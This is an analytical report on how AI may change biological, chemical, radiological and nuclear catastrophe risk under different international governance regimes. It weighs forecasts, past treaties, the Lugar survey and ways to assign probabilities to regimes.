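The size of the accident risk is uncertain even without AI. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected 0.68 laboratory escapes that kill at least 1,000 people by 2050, and the median specialist expected 0.5. Righetti notes that the analysts Ron Fouchier and Lynn Klotz reached very different conclusions about laboratory accidents in 2015. There is no good estimate of how much AI will add to this risk. The institute's later survey counted accidental releases as human-caused, so part of its 0.3 per cent estimate would remain even if nobody attempted an attack.

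### Dangers of coordination

Coordination has risks of its own, and a fair comparison has to count them against its benefits.

One is false assurance. When American DNA sellers could vouch for their own screening, some screened badly, yet a customer or a minister could have believed that the problem was under control. In the illustration above, a large epidemic is about a third as likely under coordinated governance as under absent governance. If coordination made governments feel so safe that they neglected vaccines and surveillance, and the average epidemic became three times as deadly as a result, expected deaths would be about the same under both regimes.

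Common systems can also fail together. Suppose a dangerous order has to get past two checks that each miss 10 per cent of such orders. If the checks fail independently, 1 per cent get through. If both use the same software and miss the same orders, 10 per cent get through. A study in *Science* found a weakness shared by several DNA screening tools, which their developers have since patched. Using a variety of tools reduces this danger but makes it more likely that some sellers have a poor one. A common minimum standard with different tools, tested by outsiders, seems better than either a single tool or no standard.

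Outsiders can't verify compliance with a screening rule without knowing which sellers screen, but IFP advises against publishing a list of them because it would help attackers find the sellers that don't. Inspectors may need to see information that the public can't, and the public would then have to trust the inspectors.

The most serious danger is concentrated power. Rules that keep frontier models closed leave a few companies and governments in control of them. Customer checks create records of who studies what, which a repressive government could use for other purposes. Inspections can also serve national interests. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

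Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, describes a scenario in which surveillance that is necessary to stop terrorists expands into permanent political control. Martin points out that measures against rogue attackers can make this outcome more likely. The report rates a stable global dictatorship as less plausible than a catastrophic war, but its scores are intuitive judgements on a scale of one to ten, so they can't be compared with a yearly risk of 0.4 or 1.25 per cent.

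Some forms of coordination carry less of this danger than others. Screening a DNA order requires information about only one purchase, whereas monitoring everyone who might misuse an AI model would involve a large part of the population. The illustration suggests that screening could also deliver much of the benefit of full coordination, so it is the better measure to start with because it is less intrusive.

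### State programmes and nuclear war

The largest gap in the evidence is that no one has published an estimate of how the risk of states using biological weapons differs under coordinated, partial and absent governance.

In unconditional forecasts from the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by non-state groups by 2050, counting only attacks that each kill at least 100,000 people. States account for about four fifths of that total, so a comparison of regimes that covers only lone attackers may miss most of the danger. The specialists' median forecasts were zero for both, which is hard to reconcile with their estimate of a 3 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity. Williams suggests that some forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific ways a catastrophe could happen.

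Forecasters in the tournament also had to guess which policies governments would adopt, and they folded that guess into one overall estimate. Williams calls this a limitation and suggests asking for separate estimates under different policies. Until someone collects such estimates for state programmes, the case for biological inspectors depends on history and on the argument that governments fear exposure.

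There are better estimates for nuclear war, though they don't isolate the effect of AI. Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, or about 0.25 per cent a year. The median superforecaster gave 1 per cent, or about 0.05 per cent a year.

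The participants also considered six policies. The median expert thought all six together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42 per cent. Experts thought the most popular policy, a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, would cut the risk by 25 per cent. The second most popular was for each of those states to review how its own weapons might go off by accident or mistake, which it can do without waiting for its rivals. Experts thought these reviews would cut the risk by 20 per cent.

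Halving the risk the experts estimated would prevent at least 13,000 expected deaths a year (about 0.13 per cent of 10 million), roughly as many as Righetti attributes to AI-enabled lone attackers. But the six policies aren't the same as coordinated governance of AI in nuclear command, whose effect nobody has estimated. The median survey participant also thought that making missile submarines easier to detect wouldn't change the risk, which is a reason to doubt one of the worries about AI.

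These numbers also mask deep disagreement about how escalation works, which Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) identifies as the main source of the extraordinary uncertainty in such estimates. Experts differ over which events would lead to nuclear use and, to a lesser extent, over whether anyone could control a war after the first weapon is used. Adding more forecasters would not resolve these differences.

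### The weapons under each regime

There are no estimates by regime for chemical and radiological weapons, so the table gives directions instead of probabilities. The second column shows what happens as AI improves and nobody enforces any rules. The third and fourth columns compare the other two regimes with that case. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence for each weapon.

| Weapon and source of harm | Absent, as AI improves | Partial, compared with absent | Coordinated, compared with absent | Main cause of the difference | Strength of evidence |
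|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, small groups | Rises, perhaps sharply | Slightly lower; much lower if most DNA sellers screen | Much lower | Access to capable models and synthetic DNA | Moderate on direction, weak on size |
| Biological, states | Unknown, may rise | Little different | Probably lower if inspectors have real access | Chance of exposure, and fear of rivals | Very weak; no estimates by regime |
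| Biological, accidents | Rises with the number of laboratories | Lower roughly in proportion to the laboratories covered | Lower | Safety practice and early detection | Weak |
| Chemical | Rises somewhat | Lower for large attacks | Lower, above all for attacks by states | Large quantities, and destruction of stockpiles | Moderate on stockpiles, weak on AI |
| Radiological | Rises slightly; few deaths | Somewhat lower | Lower | Security of strong sources | Weak |
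| Nuclear, small groups | Very low while owners guard their material | Lower | Lowest | Control of fissile material | Strong on the obstacle, weak on AI |
| Nuclear, existing arsenals | May rise | Lower where states take their own precautions | Lower, perhaps by half | False alarms, and fear of a first strike | Expert opinion only |

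## How probabilities are assigned to the three regimes

Nobody knows which kind of governance the world will have in 2030, so a single estimate of the risk has to average over the three regimes. The formula for total risk multiplies the risk under each regime by that regime's probability and adds the three results. The probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so the definitions of the regimes can't overlap or leave gaps.

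### How much the weights matter

Suppose a pessimist and an optimist about diplomacy both accept the illustrative yearly risks given above for an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and disagree only about which regime is coming.

| | Coordinated (risk 0.4%) | Partial (risk 1.0%) | Absent (risk 1.25%) | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist's weights | 10% | 60% | 30% | 1.02% |
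| Optimist's weights | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.87% |

The optimist thinks coordinated governance is three times as likely, yet arrives at a total only about a seventh lower. Even knowing the regime for certain would only narrow the total to between 0.4 and 1.25 per cent, depending on the regime, which is a threefold range. Righetti's range for the yearly risk once AI has the dangerous abilities is 0.15 to 13 per cent, an 85-fold spread under a single set of rules. Uncertainty about attackers and AI models therefore affects the total far more than uncertainty about diplomacy.

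Regime probabilities still matter because governments can change them. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from absent to coordinated governance would lower the yearly risk of an epidemic by 0.085 percentage points. If the average epidemic killed 2.5 million people, that would prevent about 2,100 expected deaths a year.

### Counting past agreements

The simplest way to estimate a regime's probability is to count how often governments have achieved something similar. Since 1945 they have concluded two nearly universal treaties on weapons of mass destruction under which inspectors check compliance, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. At a rate of two in 81 years, the chance of another within five years is 12 per cent. Including the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, raises the chance to 17 per cent.

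One could also count only the years since 1993, which have produced no such treaty. That would give a rate of zero, which is not credible. Laplace's rule of succession, an old correction for short records, gives a 13 per cent chance of a treaty in the next five years after 33 years without one.

The same method can estimate whether an agreement would last. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences after 30 years and one banning intermediate-range missiles after 31. Russia suspended its part in New START after 12. Three endings in 73 treaty-years is about 4 per cent a year, so an agreement of this kind would have roughly a two-in-three chance of lasting a decade. (This is too gloomy, because it counts only treaties that broke down.)

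Counting past cases keeps the estimate from shifting with the latest summit. But two or three cases are very few, and the count leaves out failed attempts, such as the biological protocol that the United States rejected in 2001. AI also differs from earlier weapons in ways that could raise or lower the figure. New models appear every few months, while the chemical treaty took more than a decade to negotiate, but an AI agreement could begin with fewer parties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty whose executive council would start with only the United States and China.

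### Working from incentives

Game theory can show when rivals would keep an agreement, but it gives a condition and not a probability. To get a probability, someone has to say how likely each set of inputs is. The earlier table of thresholds from Aarne and Petrie's model covers six combinations of the value of winning and the chance of catastrophe. If all six are equally likely, and each month of secret work adds four percentage points to a cheat's chance of winning, the results are:

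| Time before the other side notices a breach | Combinations in which restraint holds | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Four months | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Seven months | 1 of 6 | 17% |

These are probabilities that an agreement would survive, and they don't measure whether anyone would sign it. Aarne and Petrie deliberately consider only cases in which governments are already worried enough about AI to want an agreement. If there is a 30 per cent chance that governments are that worried, the 50 per cent in the second row becomes 15 per cent.

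The equal weights are a guess, and different weights would give different answers. The method is more useful for finding what would increase the chance of cooperation, and faster detection increases it greatly.

### Asking forecasters

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, has hosted several questions about an AI treaty between the United States and China. One, *Will any AI regulation treaty*, asks whether the two will sign an agreement to control or monitor AI development. It had only 19 forecasters around the end of 2024. A stricter question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), requires both countries to have joined one. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* shows later forecasts for both questions.

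| Question | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty signed | About the end of 2024 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Treaty signed | Later in 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Both countries party | Early 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both countries party | Later in 2025 | 16% | 25% | Not given |

In the first half of 2026, forecasters also gave a 9 per cent chance that the two countries would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029, as listed on Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*. All of these forecasts were made before Trump and Xi announced their dialogue in September 2026.

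A treaty that only monitors AI would satisfy the first two questions, but it could easily fail the tests for coordinated governance. If half of such treaties had real checks and penalties, the 16 per cent chance by 2030 would fall to 8 per cent, close to the pessimist's 10 per cent.

None of the questions covers DNA screening, where coordination could do the most good. Countries could pass compatible screening laws without signing an AI agreement, or sign a treaty against superintelligence without adding rules on DNA sales.

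Forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers gave median dates 69 years apart for two events that sound nearly the same: 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Some forecasters break the question into steps. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How long will reaching a Risk Awareness Moment and CHARTS* first estimates when policy elites will become seriously alarmed about AI, and puts the chance of that happening by 2026 at about 60 per cent in one scenario. An agreement would follow about four years later, an interval taken from the researcher Oliver Guest. The post's author had first guessed one to two years. The steps usefully make the reasoning easy to criticise, but each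 one adds another uncertain number. Guest's *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* is mainly about limiting training runs to keep AI itself under control, so estimates of this kind don't apply directly to weapons.

Narrower questions may be more useful to a diplomat, who can't do much with a 16 per cent chance of a treaty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project in which professional forecasters judge how likely particular confidence-building measures between the United States and China are to succeed, which could help a diplomat choose between them.

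### Twenty years after the Lugar survey

Forecasts about AI treaties are too recent for anyone to judge them, but a famous set of forecasts about weapons of mass destruction is now old enough. In late 2004 and early 2005, the American senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts, and 85 replied. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, published these results:

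| Type of attack | Average, five years | Median, five years | Average, ten years | Median, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Biological | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Chemical | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% |
| Radiological | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% |

People mostly remember a different figure, a 50 per cent chance of some CBRN attack within five years. Lugar inferred this figure; nobody had asked the experts to estimate it. He wrote that the combined risk was "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70 per cent over ten. CBS News reported the five-year figure as the experts' conclusion, and Righetti repeats it as their estimate.

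Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, could not find any combination of the averages or medians that produces those two figures. Multiplying the median chances of no attack comes close. Over five years, this gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.52, or a 48 per cent chance of at least one attack. The ten-year medians give 67 per cent. The ten-year chemical median looks like a misprint, because Booker and colleagues counted only 35 of the 80 answers below 20 per cent. With a median of 20 per cent, the ten-year result is 69 per cent. This calculation treats the four risks as independent, which Lugar warned readers not to do, so the two figures may not have come from it.

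By 2024, according to Booker and colleagues, none of the attacks in the questionnaire had happened. A single five-year period without an attack can't refute a 50 per cent forecast. Late in 2009, a writer at the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be dreadful for the five-year estimates to be valid. This was mistaken, because even the 27 per cent estimate for a radiological attack left a 73 per cent chance of no attack. The longer record is stronger evidence against the experts' forecasts. If the chance of an attack had been 50 per cent in each of the four five-year periods after 2005, the chance of no attack in all four would have been only 6 per cent.

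Whether the forecasts came true also depends on definitions. The chemical question covered only attacks by terrorists, so the Syrian government's 2013 nerve agent attack doesn't count. But Lugar's summary referred to "some type of WMD attack" in the next decade, and on that wording the forecast came true.

The survey's forecasts of nuclear proliferation are the most relevant to regime probabilities. On average, the experts expected 1.8 new nuclear-armed states within five years, four within ten and 7.5 within twenty. By the end of the twenty years, in 2025, there was at most one, North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006. Only three of the 63 experts who answered had predicted fewer than two. The experts badly underestimated how well the nuclear regime would hold or badly overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb, and either error is a good reason to be wary of confident pessimism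 today.

Lugar never presented his survey as a scientific poll. He chose experts he respected and wanted to draw attention to the danger. In an appendix to the same study, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) quote the journalist Carl Bialik, who argued in 2005 that arms experts tend to overstate risk because a bigger danger makes their expertise more valuable. Many of the experts may also have written 50 per cent to mean "I don't know". For a radiological attack within ten years, 21 per cent of the answers fell between 50 and 59 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the band below and 1 per cent in the band above.

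Booker and colleagues advise asking experts for a range and for their reasoning, which would have helped but wouldn't have produced more attacks to test the forecasts against. As an illustration, they also took the survey as a starting point and adjusted it for the years without an attack. The average chance of a nuclear attack within five years fell only from 16.4 to 12.8 per cent. Someone who starts with a strong opinion about a rare event may hold it for decades without seeing much evidence against it.

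### Signs of cooperation and fragmentation

Forecasts can go out of date quickly, so it helps to track what governments do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rates how prepared 24 countries are to govern civilian AI, using 22 indicators and evidence up to the end of August. Most do fairly well on institutions but worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent (seven at most) have reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents or governing open-source models. Many countries therefore have a body in charge of AI but none that checks compliance, which would fail the tests for coordinated governance.

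Bayes' rule can update the probability of a regime when new evidence appears. Suppose the chance of coordinated AI governance by 2030 is 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. The United States and China then announce a dialogue, which is 1.5 times as likely if they are heading for real limits as if they are not. The odds rise to 1.5 to 9, or 14 per cent. Two months later, the United States tightens its chip controls, which is 0.7 times as likely if limits are coming as if they are not. The chance falls back to about 10 per cent. The multipliers are invented, but they are close to 1 because governments that will never accept limits also hold dialogues and restrict exports.

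According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would favour slower development, but they worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence that governance will be coordinated. Stronger evidence would be something governments would rarely do unless they were serious about coordinating, such as letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

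Cooperation on technical matters may not spread to other areas. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, predicts that rivals will work together on standards and safety while competing over strategic uses of AI. Max cites the energy trade between Europe and Russia, which continued through a deep political crisis without changing how Moscow saw NATO. On this view, a shared testing standard shouldn't raise the estimated probability of a grand bargain by much. It could still be a good sign for biosecurity, because DNA screening is the kind of technical matter on which rivals can cooperate.

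### Scenarios without probabilities

Many organisations describe several futures without assigning probabilities to them. In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the Canadian government held a workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the workshop's five scenarios, which range from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls. They ask readers to set likelihood aside for a while and consider "What if they occurred?" *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, also has five scenarios, each with two endings. Policymakers can use them to find out where a policy would fail.

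In February 2025, NTI and the Munich Security Conference asked senior leaders to respond to a single scenario in which extremists used AI to engineer a virus that killed 60 million people. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, O'Prey and Teran's report on the exercise, calls the scenario plausible and recommends acting now.

Exercises like these are good at exposing missing plans and getting officials to think about things they would rather ignore. They are much less helpful for setting a budget, because "plausible" seems compatible with an annual chance of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. For an event that would kill 60 million people, the first gives an expected 60,000 deaths a year and the second gives 600.

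The authors don't really avoid probabilities either. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a stall in AI progress unlikely, and the Centre for Future Generations says the same of any future without disruption. They also had to choose five scenarios from an endless number, and presumably left out those they thought too far-fetched.

RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a workshop that RAND Europe held in Paris with NTI, where about 25 experts wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to measurable signs of risk, with responses that governments agree on in advance. Such "if-then" rules work without a forecast of when the trigger will come, but someone still has to decide where to set the trigger and how much to spend on preparing the response. Both decisions depend on how likely the danger is.

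### Whether decisions need numbers

Climate scientists have also argued over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios for future emissions and declined to say which were more likely. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected that people would then make up their own probabilities, and that experts would do it better. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on choices people haven't made yet. They argued that assigning probabilities to such choices would give a false impression of scientific knowledge.

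Both sides were partly right. Much as Schneider had feared, many later studies treated a very high emissions scenario as "business as usual", although its designers had not presented it as the most likely future. But solar power became far cheaper than most experts expected, so probabilities assigned in 2000 would probably have been badly wrong.

The alternative to assigning probabilities is to look for a policy that does tolerably well in every future. Researchers at RAND developed a version of this approach called robust decision making, which tests a policy against a very large number of possible futures to see when it fails. Sarma and colleagues, also at RAND, take a similar view of AI in a text drafted mostly by language models. They recommend using forecasts to organise scenarios, and point out that an official who knows an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still doesn't know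 whether a particular action would change that chance. They would rather ask what happens under different policies. Separating conditional risks from regime probabilities serves the same purpose.

A hypothetical example shows when the two approaches lead to different choices. A government can afford either domestic measures, such as disease surveillance, or an office to verify an international agreement, but not both. The domestic measures reduce the risk by the same proportion under every regime. The office halves the risk under coordinated governance but does not reduce it under the other two regimes. The table shows how many percentage points each option takes off the yearly risk.

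| Regime | Strong home measures (20% reduction) | Weak home measures (5% reduction) | Verification office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Partial | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Absent | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Average with the pessimist's weights | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Average with the optimist's weights | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

If the home measures are strong, they are the better choice under either set of weights. The office would be better only if coordinated governance were more than about 60 per cent likely. The choice is the same whether the chance is 10 or 30 per cent, so people who distrust probabilities can leave them out here without changing the result.

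If the home measures are weak, the pessimist should choose them and the optimist should choose the office. A common rule for choosing without probabilities is to minimise the largest possible regret. A government that picked the weak home measures could miss out on up to 0.18 points of risk reduction, compared with up to 0.06 for one that picked the office. The rule therefore favours the office even if coordinated governance has only a 1 per cent chance, which can't be right.

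A government can sensibly start by working out how likely a regime would have to be to change its decision. The exact probability matters only if reasonable estimates fall on both sides of that level, because otherwise they all lead to the same decision. The government can also look for a third option, such as paying for home measures now and training a few inspectors who could staff an office later.

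### What the formula hides

The formula treats each regime as fixed for the whole period, but a treaty signed in 2030 would not reduce the risk in 2027. If there is a 16 per cent chance that a treaty is signed within five years, and it is equally likely to be signed at any point, the chance of one being in place averages about 8 per cent over those years. The delay between signing and entry into force lowers that average further.

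Disasters can also lead to agreements, as lesser shocks already have. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and the Additional Protocol each followed a failure of earlier controls. In its background analysis, the Centre for Future Generations considers deep collaboration between the United States and China unlikely if AI progress slows, unless serious accidents or misuse bring it about.

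Suppose that under partial governance there is a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, that half of all catastrophes lead to coordinated governance, and that governments also have a 1 per cent chance of agreeing to coordinate in a year without a catastrophe. The chance of coordinated governance within ten years is then about 14 per cent, but roughly a third of that comes from futures in which a catastrophe has already happened. Multiplying 14 per cent by the low risk under coordinated governance would leave out the deaths in the catastrophes that led to agreement. Coordination can also look useless in historical data, because governments often adopt rules just after the worst events.

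Fragmentation can also raise several dangers at once. Rivals who won't share pathogen samples may also stop warning each other about missile launches. If two kinds of catastrophe each have an average yearly chance of 1 per cent and are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 0.01 per cent. If instead each has a 2 per cent chance in a fragmented world and none in a cooperative one, and the two worlds are equally likely, the chance of both is 0.02 per cent. The expected number of catastrophes is the same, but the chance of both in one year is twice as high, and each would make the other harder to handle.

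Governance may be absent because governments neglected to write rules or because they are close to war. The second case is surely more dangerous, especially when it comes to the risk from state weapons programmes, but a single estimate of risk under absent governance does not distinguish between the two.

### What a justified estimate should state

A regime's probability is worth arguing about only if someone else could tell when it had turned out wrong, so the regime first needs a precise definition. "International coordination on AI biosecurity" is too vague to check. A better event would be that the United States, China and the European Union all have laws in force that require every DNA seller to screen customers and orders, with outside tests and penalties. These three jurisdictions together have about 70 per cent of the world's sellers of gene-length DNA.

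The estimate also needs a time horizon, such as the end of 2030, because a probability without one is close to meaningless. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) includes the time horizon among the basic questions for any analysis of nuclear risk.

Given the state of screening law in late 2026, 80 per cent seems a fair estimate of the chance that the EU, which is closest, will adopt a rule for every seller. The United States and China have further to go, and 40 per cent is a reasonable guess for each. If the three decisions were independent, the chance of all three adopting such a rule would be 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 13 per cent. The chance is probably higher, because one big market's rules put pressure on the others, but it can't exceed the 40 per cent estimated for the United States or China alone.

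A reasonable estimate is about 20 per cent, with a range from 10 to 40. The range is a judgement, and it should be wide because nobody has much of a track record in forecasting events like this.

Forecasters should also state in advance what would change their estimate. If China published a draft law, the Chinese figure might rise to 70 per cent, raising the simple product from 13 to 22 per cent. If the next Congress ignored the screening bills, the American figure might fall to 20 per cent and the product to 6 per cent.
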